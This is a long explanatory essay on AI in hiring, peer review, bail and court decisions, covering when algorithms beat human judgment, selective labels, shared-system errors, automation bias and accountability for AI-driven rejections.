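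He then invented data on 6,000 applicants and used AI coding tools to reconstruct the software from the company's patents. His reconstruction rated a medically precise description of the leave far above "personal reasons". Kelley Drye reports that the company denies its AI scored or ranked applicants in his round, so he may have reconstructed something that never affected him. Even if he was right, acting on the result would have meant telling employers about his illness, which he had good reason to keep private.

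Some tools do give feedback, and one piece of it led to a legal complaint. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed the complaint against the interview software company HireVue and the software maker Intuit, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous applicant. According to Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, it alleges that an AI video interview discriminated against her and produced feedback advising her to "practice active listening". This was bad advice for a deaf applicant, and evidence that the software might have been judging her on her hearing.

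With lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday* already in the courts, an employer's lawyers could easily conclude that it is safer to say nothing. That would fit what 41 people who make, buy or advise on hiring software told researchers at King's College London. The university's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) reports that employers and AI companies often treated questions of fairness as legal and reputational risks to manage. But silence would have made the problem harder to find without making the software any fairer to deaf applicants.

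Employers have other reasons to hesitate. The trade site People Managing People points out that many can't see how their software weighs facts, and that its explanation may simplify what it actually did. Repeating that explanation to applicants might mislead them. Applicants may also dispute the reasons they get, and answering thousands of them takes time. And if an employer explains that its software scores one phrase higher than another, applicants will switch to the higher-scoring one.

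Sometimes there is also no useful reason to give. The applicant ranked 26th out of 500 may have done nothing wrong. She might have got the job if the employer had found time to read one more application.

Facts are safer to share than judgments. An employer can tell an applicant that the job requires a licence she doesn't have, or give her the result of a standard test. PSG's English test places applicants on a widely used scale from beginner to proficient. A rejected applicant who learned her level would know whether to work on her English before applying again, and she couldn't raise that level by rewording her CV. PSG could benefit too, since about 8% of applicants applied more than once during the three-month trial.

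## When is a machine's decision better than a person's?

An AI decision only has to be better than the human decision it would replace. People often make worse decisions than they think they do, and there is good evidence that machines do better at some kinds of decision.

### When two committees judge the same papers

The NeurIPS experiments with two committees show how inconsistent human decisions can be. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger repeat in 2021.

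| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The random figure for 2021 comes from the average acceptance rate of 22.7%. If two committees each accepted that share at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but they were closer to chance than to full agreement.

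When the 2021 organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

A machine can apply the same preferences to every paper, even if its scores vary a little between runs. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. A standard formula separates the two kinds of error:

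average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the judgments are off on average, and noise is how much they vary around that average. Suppose an examiner's marks are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a mean squared error of 100. A machine that always marks 6 points too low has a mean squared error of 36, and the exam board can remove that error by adding 6 points to every mark. But if the machine is harsh only on unusual answers, the board can't correct it so easily, and students who give such answers lose marks every time.

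### Formulas against experts

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as success in training or reoffending. The rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000 and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts did worse relative to the rules when the information included an interview.

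Consistency explains part of this advantage. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, describes a model that researchers trained only to predict which defendants judges would release. Its decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own, because the model had learned the judges' general approach but applied it consistently.

These studies don't show that a chatbot should replace an expert. The rules combined a fixed set of facts that someone had already collected, and researchers could check the predictions against what happened later. A general language model's assessments of CVs usually haven't been checked this way, so in that respect the model is more like another expert than one of Meehl's formulas.

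### Bail and hiring

Judges in the United States have to predict what defendants will do if released before trial. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on cases from New York City and simulated its decisions. They estimated that it could cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. *Man and machine* reports that judges struggled most with high-risk defendants, and that the stricter judges did not concentrate on jailing them.

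By contrast, a randomized trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that giving judges a risk score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The trial did not test the algorithm that Kleinberg's team built, so both results may be right. A court would need evidence about the particular system it planned to use.

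In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied a job test at 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer in jobs that the typical worker left after about three months.

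The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. Hires stayed about 6% less time if their manager's rate of exceptions was one standard deviation above average. Managers might still have had good reasons for their exceptions, such as an unusually weak group of green applicants, so the researchers looked at people whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellow ones, a difference that could be due to chance. At the firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get noticeably more productive workers.

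The 25% gain came from a test that advised managers, so it isn't evidence for removing them. The results on exceptions are better evidence for limiting how often managers overrule the test, although allowing a few exceptions may still be better than allowing none. Workers in these jobs worked alone on a single type of task, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled work.

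### Speed and uniform treatment

People often don't have time to judge every case carefully. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed four million applications that employers had screened with software from one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, which would take a recruiter 120 hours to read at three minutes each. In practice, many applicants would get no human judgment.

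Researchers can test algorithms in ways they can't test people, such as by having hundreds of algorithms assess the same large group of job applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, which showed how each applicant would have done almost anywhere.

This kind of testing can also uncover unfairness. Overall, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rough threshold for concern. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about one in ten positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

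### The missing outcomes of rejected people

A bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and an employer doesn't find out how well the applicants it turned away would have done. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calls this the selective-labels problem, in which an outcome, or label, exists only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medicine has the same problem when doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill.

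Suppose 300 people with almost no credit history apply for a loan. A loan officer talks to each of them and approves the 100 with the most convincing plans, and 90 of those repay. The bank records the repayments but not the conversations. An algorithm trained on these records predicts that 90% of such applicants will repay, and recommends lending to all 300. If half of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, the true rate is 190 out of 300, or 63%.

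The bank can't learn this from its records. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 97%, if all of them would have. To narrow that range, the bank has to assume something about people it never lent to. The officer knew something that the records don't show, so the common assumption that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded facts is wrong here. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore treats cases with such hidden knowledge separately and derives only a range of possible results for them.

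Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another, with similar cases, releases 70. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and use the algorithm to select the 20 with the highest predicted risk for jail. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the 70 the strict judge released. This fairly tests which additional defendants to jail, but it can't show whether the algorithm could safely release the ten whom even the lenient judge jailed.

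Rejected papers are easier to track because authors often publish them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and counted their citations. But rejection can reduce a paper's readership, so the count may understate how many citations the paper would have received if NeurIPS had accepted it.

### When people disagree about the standard

A borrower repays or doesn't, and an employer can count the days until a worker leaves. Nobody can look up later whether a paper was original enough. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

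score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general severity + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Apart from differences in reviewers' severity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share (a variance of 1.27, compared with 1.28 for the part they did share). Even people who know a paper thoroughly disagree about its merit. In a NeurIPS 2021 survey, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

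Citations don't settle the question. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05), partly because accepted papers all scored fairly well, so their scores varied less. Scores did predict citations among the rejected papers. But many researchers would deny that a heavily cited paper must be a good one.

If people disagree about what counts as merit, no one can show that a machine judges it more accurately. The machine can only apply one view of merit more consistently. That may still be fairer than leaving the decision to whichever reviewers an author happens to get, but someone has to choose the view and defend it. Some evidence also suggests that experts contribute more in science than in simple service work. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers' opinions of scientific proposals contained useful information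 that CVs and other numerical measures lacked.

Even when outcomes can be measured, judging which decision is better can depend on values. *Man and machine* describes a simulation of sentencing in Virginia in which always following an algorithm's recommendations against prison led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The state legislature had introduced the algorithm to keep low-risk people out of prison, so the result was a success by that standard, but someone who cared more about preventing crime could call it a failure.

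### One system used everywhere

So far we have compared one machine with one person, but a machine can replace thousands of people at once. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share one system that makes the same error everywhere, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer would discover the problem by checking its own accuracy.

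This matters even if the employers use separate systems that share only some errors. Suppose all ten systems misjudge the same 5% of good applicants, and the rest of their errors are independent. The chance that all ten reject a good applicant is then about 5%, nearly 500,000 times higher than if all their errors were independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a system can also hurt the employers who use it. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant remaining. In a simplified example, one applicant is outstanding and several others are ordinary. Each firm's recruiter overlooks the outstanding applicant 40% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms overlooks her 20% of the time.

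| Who ranks the applicants | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter at each firm | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| The algorithm at A, a recruiter at B | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| The algorithm at both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm, and firm B then gains by adopting it too. Once both use it, each is less likely to hire her than when they used their own recruiters, because neither can catch the algorithm's mistake. This happens only when the algorithm is moderately better than the recruiters. If it overlooked her less than 16% of the time, sharing it would be better than using two separate recruiters. The best result in the table comes from one firm using the algorithm and the other using its own recruiter.

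Economists disagree about how large the overall loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that sharing advice doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But even if the average loss is small, a few people may be unable to get a job anywhere.

### How often do systems fail the same people?

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems that recognised speech, facial expressions or the mood of a text. On each of 11 datasets, the three systems tested all failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. On one set of spoken digits, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they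 all failed on 12.9%.

Improving one system did little for the people who most needed it, those whom the other systems had also got wrong. Only about 10% of the errors it fixed were in these cases, although they made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Some cases may simply be harder, and these systems date from 2020 to 2022. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten employers that buy from ten suppliers might still get far fewer than ten independent opinions.

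In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied for four positions got a negative recommendation for all four. If the recommendations had been independent of each other, with an average negative rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got ten negative recommendations.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, whose rejections were about independent of one another. But the experiment's designers tried to make the applications equally appealing, which weakens the contrast because employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so several good recruiters might reject the same unsuitable person. The pymetrics data don't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

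Human errors aren't always independent either. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with AI models on images of skin disease, the dermatologists were more likely than the models to be right or wrong together. The pymetrics models were also far from unanimous. Of the 495 models, 52 would have recommended even the least successful of the 939 applicants.

### Can shared feedback make work more alike?

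Feedback could narrow the range of work in a similar way if everyone gets it from the same few models, especially since AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms more than human reviewers do. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) measured a related effect on style. Participants wrote some texts alone and edited AI drafts to sound like themselves. The edited drafts were much more alike in style than the texts people wrote alone (effect size 1.42), but less alike than the unedited AI drafts. Each person's edited drafts still resembled their own writing more than other people's.

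An AI draft influences writers much more than a comment does. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models revised 86 human essays in response to experts' comments, and their versions were very different from both the original drafts and the revisions people had made. This suggests that it matters who does the rewriting. Writers who get an AI comment and decide for themselves how to respond should converge less, but neither study tested that.

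Some convergence among papers is also welcome, since papers with correct proofs are more alike than papers with different mistakes. Convergence is harmful when authors drop an unusual method or argument because the same model keeps flagging it. Authors can keep it if the model only comments, but they risk rejection if the model also decides whether to accept the paper.

### Conditions for letting a machine decide

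The case for a machine decision is strongest when people agree on an outcome and can measure it, including in some of the cases the machine would reject. An employer whose software turns down 2,000 applicants could interview a random 40 of them anyway. If eight turned out to be good, the software probably rejected about 400 good applicants. With only 40 interviews, the true number could easily be 200 or 700, but the employer would know that the software was rejecting many good people.

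Someone with the power to stop using the system also has to audit its errors, separately for each position and each group of people. Mistakes should be easy to reverse before they do lasting harm, as they are with many small software changes. Hiring mistakes often aren't. Applicants could take the pymetrics tests only once every 330 days, so one bad session could count against them for most of a year.

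Finally, people need several independent routes to the same opportunity. A referral, a work sample or a recruiter who hasn't seen the score gives a rejected applicant a better chance of a fresh judgment. A second employer that uses the same software doesn't provide an independent route, and one that uses a different supplier's software may not either.

A call centre could meet all four conditions if it let applicants retake the test, interviewed some who failed it and kept another route to being hired. A conference choosing the most important papers can't meet the first condition, however good its AI becomes, because its members don't agree on what makes a paper important.

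## Does a person who approves an AI recommendation still decide?

Institutions that don't trust an AI to decide alone often have a person approve the AI's recommendations. That person really decides only if they would reject a bad recommendation, though the law has its own tests of human involvement.

### Why people approve recommendations they should reject

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid showed two forms of automation bias: they missed events it didn't flag, and they followed its wrong instructions even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An editor makes the first mistake when she overlooks a fatal flaw that an AI review didn't mention, and the second when she rejects a sound paper because the AI misread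 a table she could have checked.

Time pressure is one reason people approve AI recommendations without checking them, especially when checking an answer takes as long as producing one. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which people accepted the AI's answer when checking its summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage.

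Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one sees. An examiner who would have given an essay 64 might give it 59 after seeing the AI's mark of 55, and still believe she made up her own mind.

People also find it hard to watch for rare errors. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a careful reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but only about every 17 hours when one in a hundred is. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon concluding that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

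Finally, a reviewer may get more blame for overriding the AI than for following it. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she can blame the software, but she alone is responsible for a wrong override. Suppose she would get four times as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly following the AI. To protect herself, she would override only when she is more than 80% sure that the AI is wrong. If both errors do equal harm, her employer would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure.

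### How a reviewer can make a good AI worse

Reviewers can also trust themselves too much. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer catches 30% of its errors, which leaves 7% of cases wrong. She also overrides 5% of its correct recommendations, which make up 90% of cases, so she adds errors in another 4.5%. The final error rate is 11.5%, higher than the 10% she would have had by approving every recommendation unread.

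If the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *o* of its correct ones, then

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*

Review reduces errors only if *c* ÷ *o* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only six times as likely. To reduce errors, she would have to catch more than 45% of the AI's errors or override less than 3.3% of its correct recommendations.

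The table shows what the same reviewer would do to a worse AI and a better one.

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of correct recommendations she could override without doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.5% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

She would presumably override a better AI less often, but she would probably also catch a smaller share of its errors. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly rejecting someone does far more harm than wrongly accepting them, an employer might let her overturn only rejections and tolerate more errors in total.

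### What 106 experiments found

Experiments suggest that the 11.5% example is realistic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (an effect size of −0.23).

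The losses came from decision tasks. Results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, where the average gain was 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The difference makes sense because a writer can take one good suggestion and ignore four bad ones, while someone deciding whether to reject an applicant has to choose one answer.

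The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

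An employer whose recruiters work alone could benefit from adding AI, since people with AI usually did better than people alone. But if the AI is more accurate than the recruiters, the employer would often do even better by letting the AI decide.

Even when people know things that the AI doesn't, that knowledge can be hard to use. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared people's answers with an AI's on 1,886 items, including factual questions and tests of spotting deception. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 77.8%. The researchers' method of combining the answers reached only 69.3%, partly because confidence was a poor guide to whose answer to use.

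### Recruiters with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants for a software job to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications. These were built from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the correct answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

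Recruiters with AI did better on average than those without it. But those with the 85%-accurate AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75%-accurate AI, followed its recommendations more often and were slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that the small gap between the two AI groups would replicate. The two groups also read different descriptions of their AI, one mentioning "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", which may have affected how hard they worked.

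The larger gap in accuracy is between the recruiters with the better AI and the AI alone, which would have been right 85% of the time. If the recruiters caught 30% of its errors, they must also have overridden about 18% of its correct recommendations. They spent less time on each application and still overrode the AI too often. Collins identifies these overrides as the problem and proposes removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

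That would be harder to justify in ordinary hiring, where nobody has a skills test with the right answers. An employer with such a test could use it to choose applicants without the AI or the recruiter.

### When the recommendation is biased

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates had comparable CVs, but their names and memberships of organisations suggested they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People who had no AI, or an AI whose recommendations were racially unbiased, chose all groups at about equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The bias could sway even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor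 or unimportant.

No real applicants lost jobs, and people might be more careful if real jobs were at stake. But more care wouldn't necessarily help, because when two candidates are equally qualified, either is a reasonable choice, and a recruiter looking at one recommendation has no error to find. The bias shows only across hundreds of choices, so an employer needs to audit the overall pattern as well as have people review individual cases.

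### Do written reasons help?

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether giving reviewers the AI's reasons helps them spot its mistakes. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They had 72 expert screeners and 156 less specialised ones, mostly students, decide which of 48 proposals should go on to the next round, drawn from the 531 submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity. Screeners worked with no AI, with bare recommendations from GPT-4, or with those recommendations plus written reasons. A timer allowed them two and a half minutes per proposal.

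Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether the project had a prototype. The other two were more subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough for outside review.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Matches when the AI advised rejection on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |
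| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The AI's reasons made no significant difference when it advised rejection on factual grounds. They did make a difference when it advised rejection on subjective grounds, where people working alone mostly disagreed with the AI and the organisers presumably most wanted human judgment. The AI influenced experts and the other screeners to a similar degree.

The AI's reasons don't seem to have led to better choices. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), screeners who got AI recommendations, with or without reasons, chose better than unaided screeners, but the reasons didn't improve their choices further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a newer version of the study, recommendations improved decisions only when they came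 without reasons. Screeners who saw reasons rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have passed.

The improvement from bare recommendations may have come simply from stricter screening. MIT Solve usually rejects about half of its submissions, but the unaided screeners passed 68%. The researchers had set the AI to reject more than half, so even crude recommendations might have helped.

The reasons were also plausible text rather than a record of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The model could write a fluent paragraph calling a proposal weak whether or not it was. With only two and a half minutes, people may have read that paragraph instead of the proposal. Medicine may have the same problem. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study of doctors and laypeople in which adding explanations to an AI's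 advice sometimes did more harm than good.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

In interviews, some of MIT Solve's screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This keeps the AI's answer from anchoring the first judgment, though the person may still defer to the AI afterwards. It also leaves a record of changed decisions. If an editor changes her mind 50 times in a year after seeing the AI's recommendation, the journal can review those 50 papers to see whether the changes were improvements.

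Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer. In an online task about choosing ingredients for meals, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI simply gave a recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff might resist them if an employer introduced them.

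The main drawback is time, because the person has to judge every case as if there were no AI. That may be reasonable for an editor with 40 papers, but a recruiter with 2,000 applications would lose the time the AI was meant to save.

### Evidence or criticism without a verdict

The AI can also leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering. A programmer could ask for evidence that a change to the login code is safe and evidence that it isn't, and then decide for herself.

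*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions in a behavioural experiment. Participants made little use of the evidence they were given. Someone short of time may not read two lists of arguments, and the framework doesn't require them to.

Tian, Amin and Yin took another approach in 2026 by having the AI criticise the person's own reasoning. Suppose a recruiter writes that an applicant has no management experience, and the AI points out that he lists running a team of six on his CV. She can check this in seconds, and she still makes the decision herself. The ICLR trial of suggestions to reviewers used a similar approach on live decisions, without changing average scores.

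This approach works only if the person first writes down her reasons, which takes time. It is also likely to miss whatever she and the AI both overlook.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

People can spend more time on each case if they see fewer of them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested selective referral, in which people see only some of the cases. The e-Assessment Association wants this approach for exam marking. The researchers paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, sometimes showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true.

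When GPT-4o was confident, people who saw its estimate were right less often than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own knowledge too much. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on their accuracy. Letting the AI decide those cases and giving people the others worked best.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases. It is confident about 800 and wrong on 2% of them, which is 16 errors. On the other 200 it would be wrong 42% of the time, which adds 84 errors and brings the overall error rate to 10%. If people read and decide only those 200 cases, a fifth of the total, and are right on 75% of them, they make 50 errors instead of 84, and the total falls to 66, or 6.6%.

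In the experiment, people did about as well on the uncertain cases without the AI's estimate as with it. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and AI rather than having both work on the same case.

As with exam marking, this works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The benefit may also shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement would send far fewer statements to people and barely beat letting the AI decide everything.

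Selective referral makes it clearer who decides. If 200 of 1,000 cases are uncertain and referred to people, people decide those 200 and the AI decides the other 800. An institution that had someone sign off on all 1,000 would only hide the fact that the AI decides the 800.

### Pointing to the page

A study of court work gives the best evidence that an approver and an AI can do well together. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the company. Staff first have to check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements, often in only a few minutes. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted such judgments. The court should have refused judgment in four cases because of serious defects, granted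 smaller judgments in four more, and required corrections in 37 before granting judgment.

The team built a tool that assesses whether each requirement is met and links its explanation to quotes and tables in the documents. For example, a reviewer who reads in the explanation that a company sued too late can click through to the page with the date of the last payment.

The researchers then had 66 law students review past cases in half a day, including training. Students with the tool judged 4.9 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 25.9% less time than those without it. On six of the seven requirements, they did at least as well as the tool alone. With the fake hotel reviews, by contrast, people made the AI's answers worse.

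This tool gives verdicts and reasons, as GPT-4 did at MIT Solve, but its reasons are much easier to check. A student can look for a date on the page, while a screener can't look up whether a proposal deserves more attention. The study didn't test the tool without quotes, so their contribution is unknown. Some requirements also had few defects. In two of these, students with the tool caught slightly fewer of the defects, but each difference came from only one or two cases.

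The study was also a simulation, with a limit of ten minutes per case and no real debtors. Court staff who use the tool for months may start to trust it without clicking the links. The team plans a year-long study at the court before deploying the tool permanently.

In scientific review, a similar tool could point to the line of a proof that doesn't follow, or a number in the abstract that differs from the one in the results. It would be less useful for deciding whether the paper is important.

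### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then. But the promise of oversight reassures the public, so governments can adopt algorithms that people would otherwise reject as too unreliable or controversial. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the recommendation.

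The experiments on recruiters and on biased recommendations support the first part of Green's argument. The study of default judgments is evidence against treating it as a general rule, because people in that study used an AI well. A reasonable reply to Green is that institutions should find out whether oversight works before relying on it.

They could do this by measuring the two rates in the formula. A journal could slip some recommendations known to be wrong into an editor's usual work, then count how many she rejects and how many correct recommendations she overturns. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The journal would have to stop the planted errors before they affected any authors. It should also keep them rare, because an editor will be more alert if one case in four is wrong than if one in a hundred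 is.

Green similarly wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval through a democratic process before they adopt it. Under that rule, an agency couldn't cite its reviewers as a safeguard if they raised the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

*To boldly go where AI must not go alone* argues that checking for errors afterwards fails when systems are reliable, because people become complacent. It proposes instead reserving certain steps for people, however capable the AI becomes. In research that sorts interview answers into themes, for example, people would refine the definitions of the themes before the AI applied them. An exam board could similarly have examiners write the mark scheme and test it on real answers. The examiners would then have decided what counts as a good answer, but someone would still need to read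 unusual answers.

Testing how well reviewers catch an algorithm's errors also can't settle whether an institution should use the algorithm at all. A university's staff might reliably catch the errors of an AI that predicts which applicants will drop out. Applicants could still object that the university shouldn't reject people for what others like them have done, and staff who check predictions one by one don't have the power to answer that objection.

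## Who answers for the decision, and how can it be challenged?

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can pass judgment and impose consequences. Under this definition, an employer that sends a rejected applicant its reasons is accountable only if the applicant, a court or a regulator can judge those reasons and impose consequences if they are bad.

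In the earlier hiring example, software ranks 500 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 25 applications. Suppose the job is for a bookkeeper, and one applicant has spent the past two years running her own bookkeeping business. The software treats those years as unemployment and ranks her 200th, so the recruiter never opens her application and sends her a standard rejection.

### Who is to blame for the ranking?

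The philosopher Andreas Matthias suggested in 2004 that nobody may be to blame in cases like this. We usually hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns from data can behave in ways its makers couldn't predict and its users can't control. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. Here, the software company's engineers never wrote a rule about self-employment, the manager who bought the software trusted the company's assurances, and the recruiter didn't know the bookkeeper existed.

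The gap in responsibility is smaller than it looks, because the employer could easily have foreseen that the software would make some errors, even if nobody foresaw this one. It still let the software rule out 475 people without checking even a sample of them. The law can also make someone pay without finding them personally at fault, as when a company has to pay for damage caused by one of its drivers.

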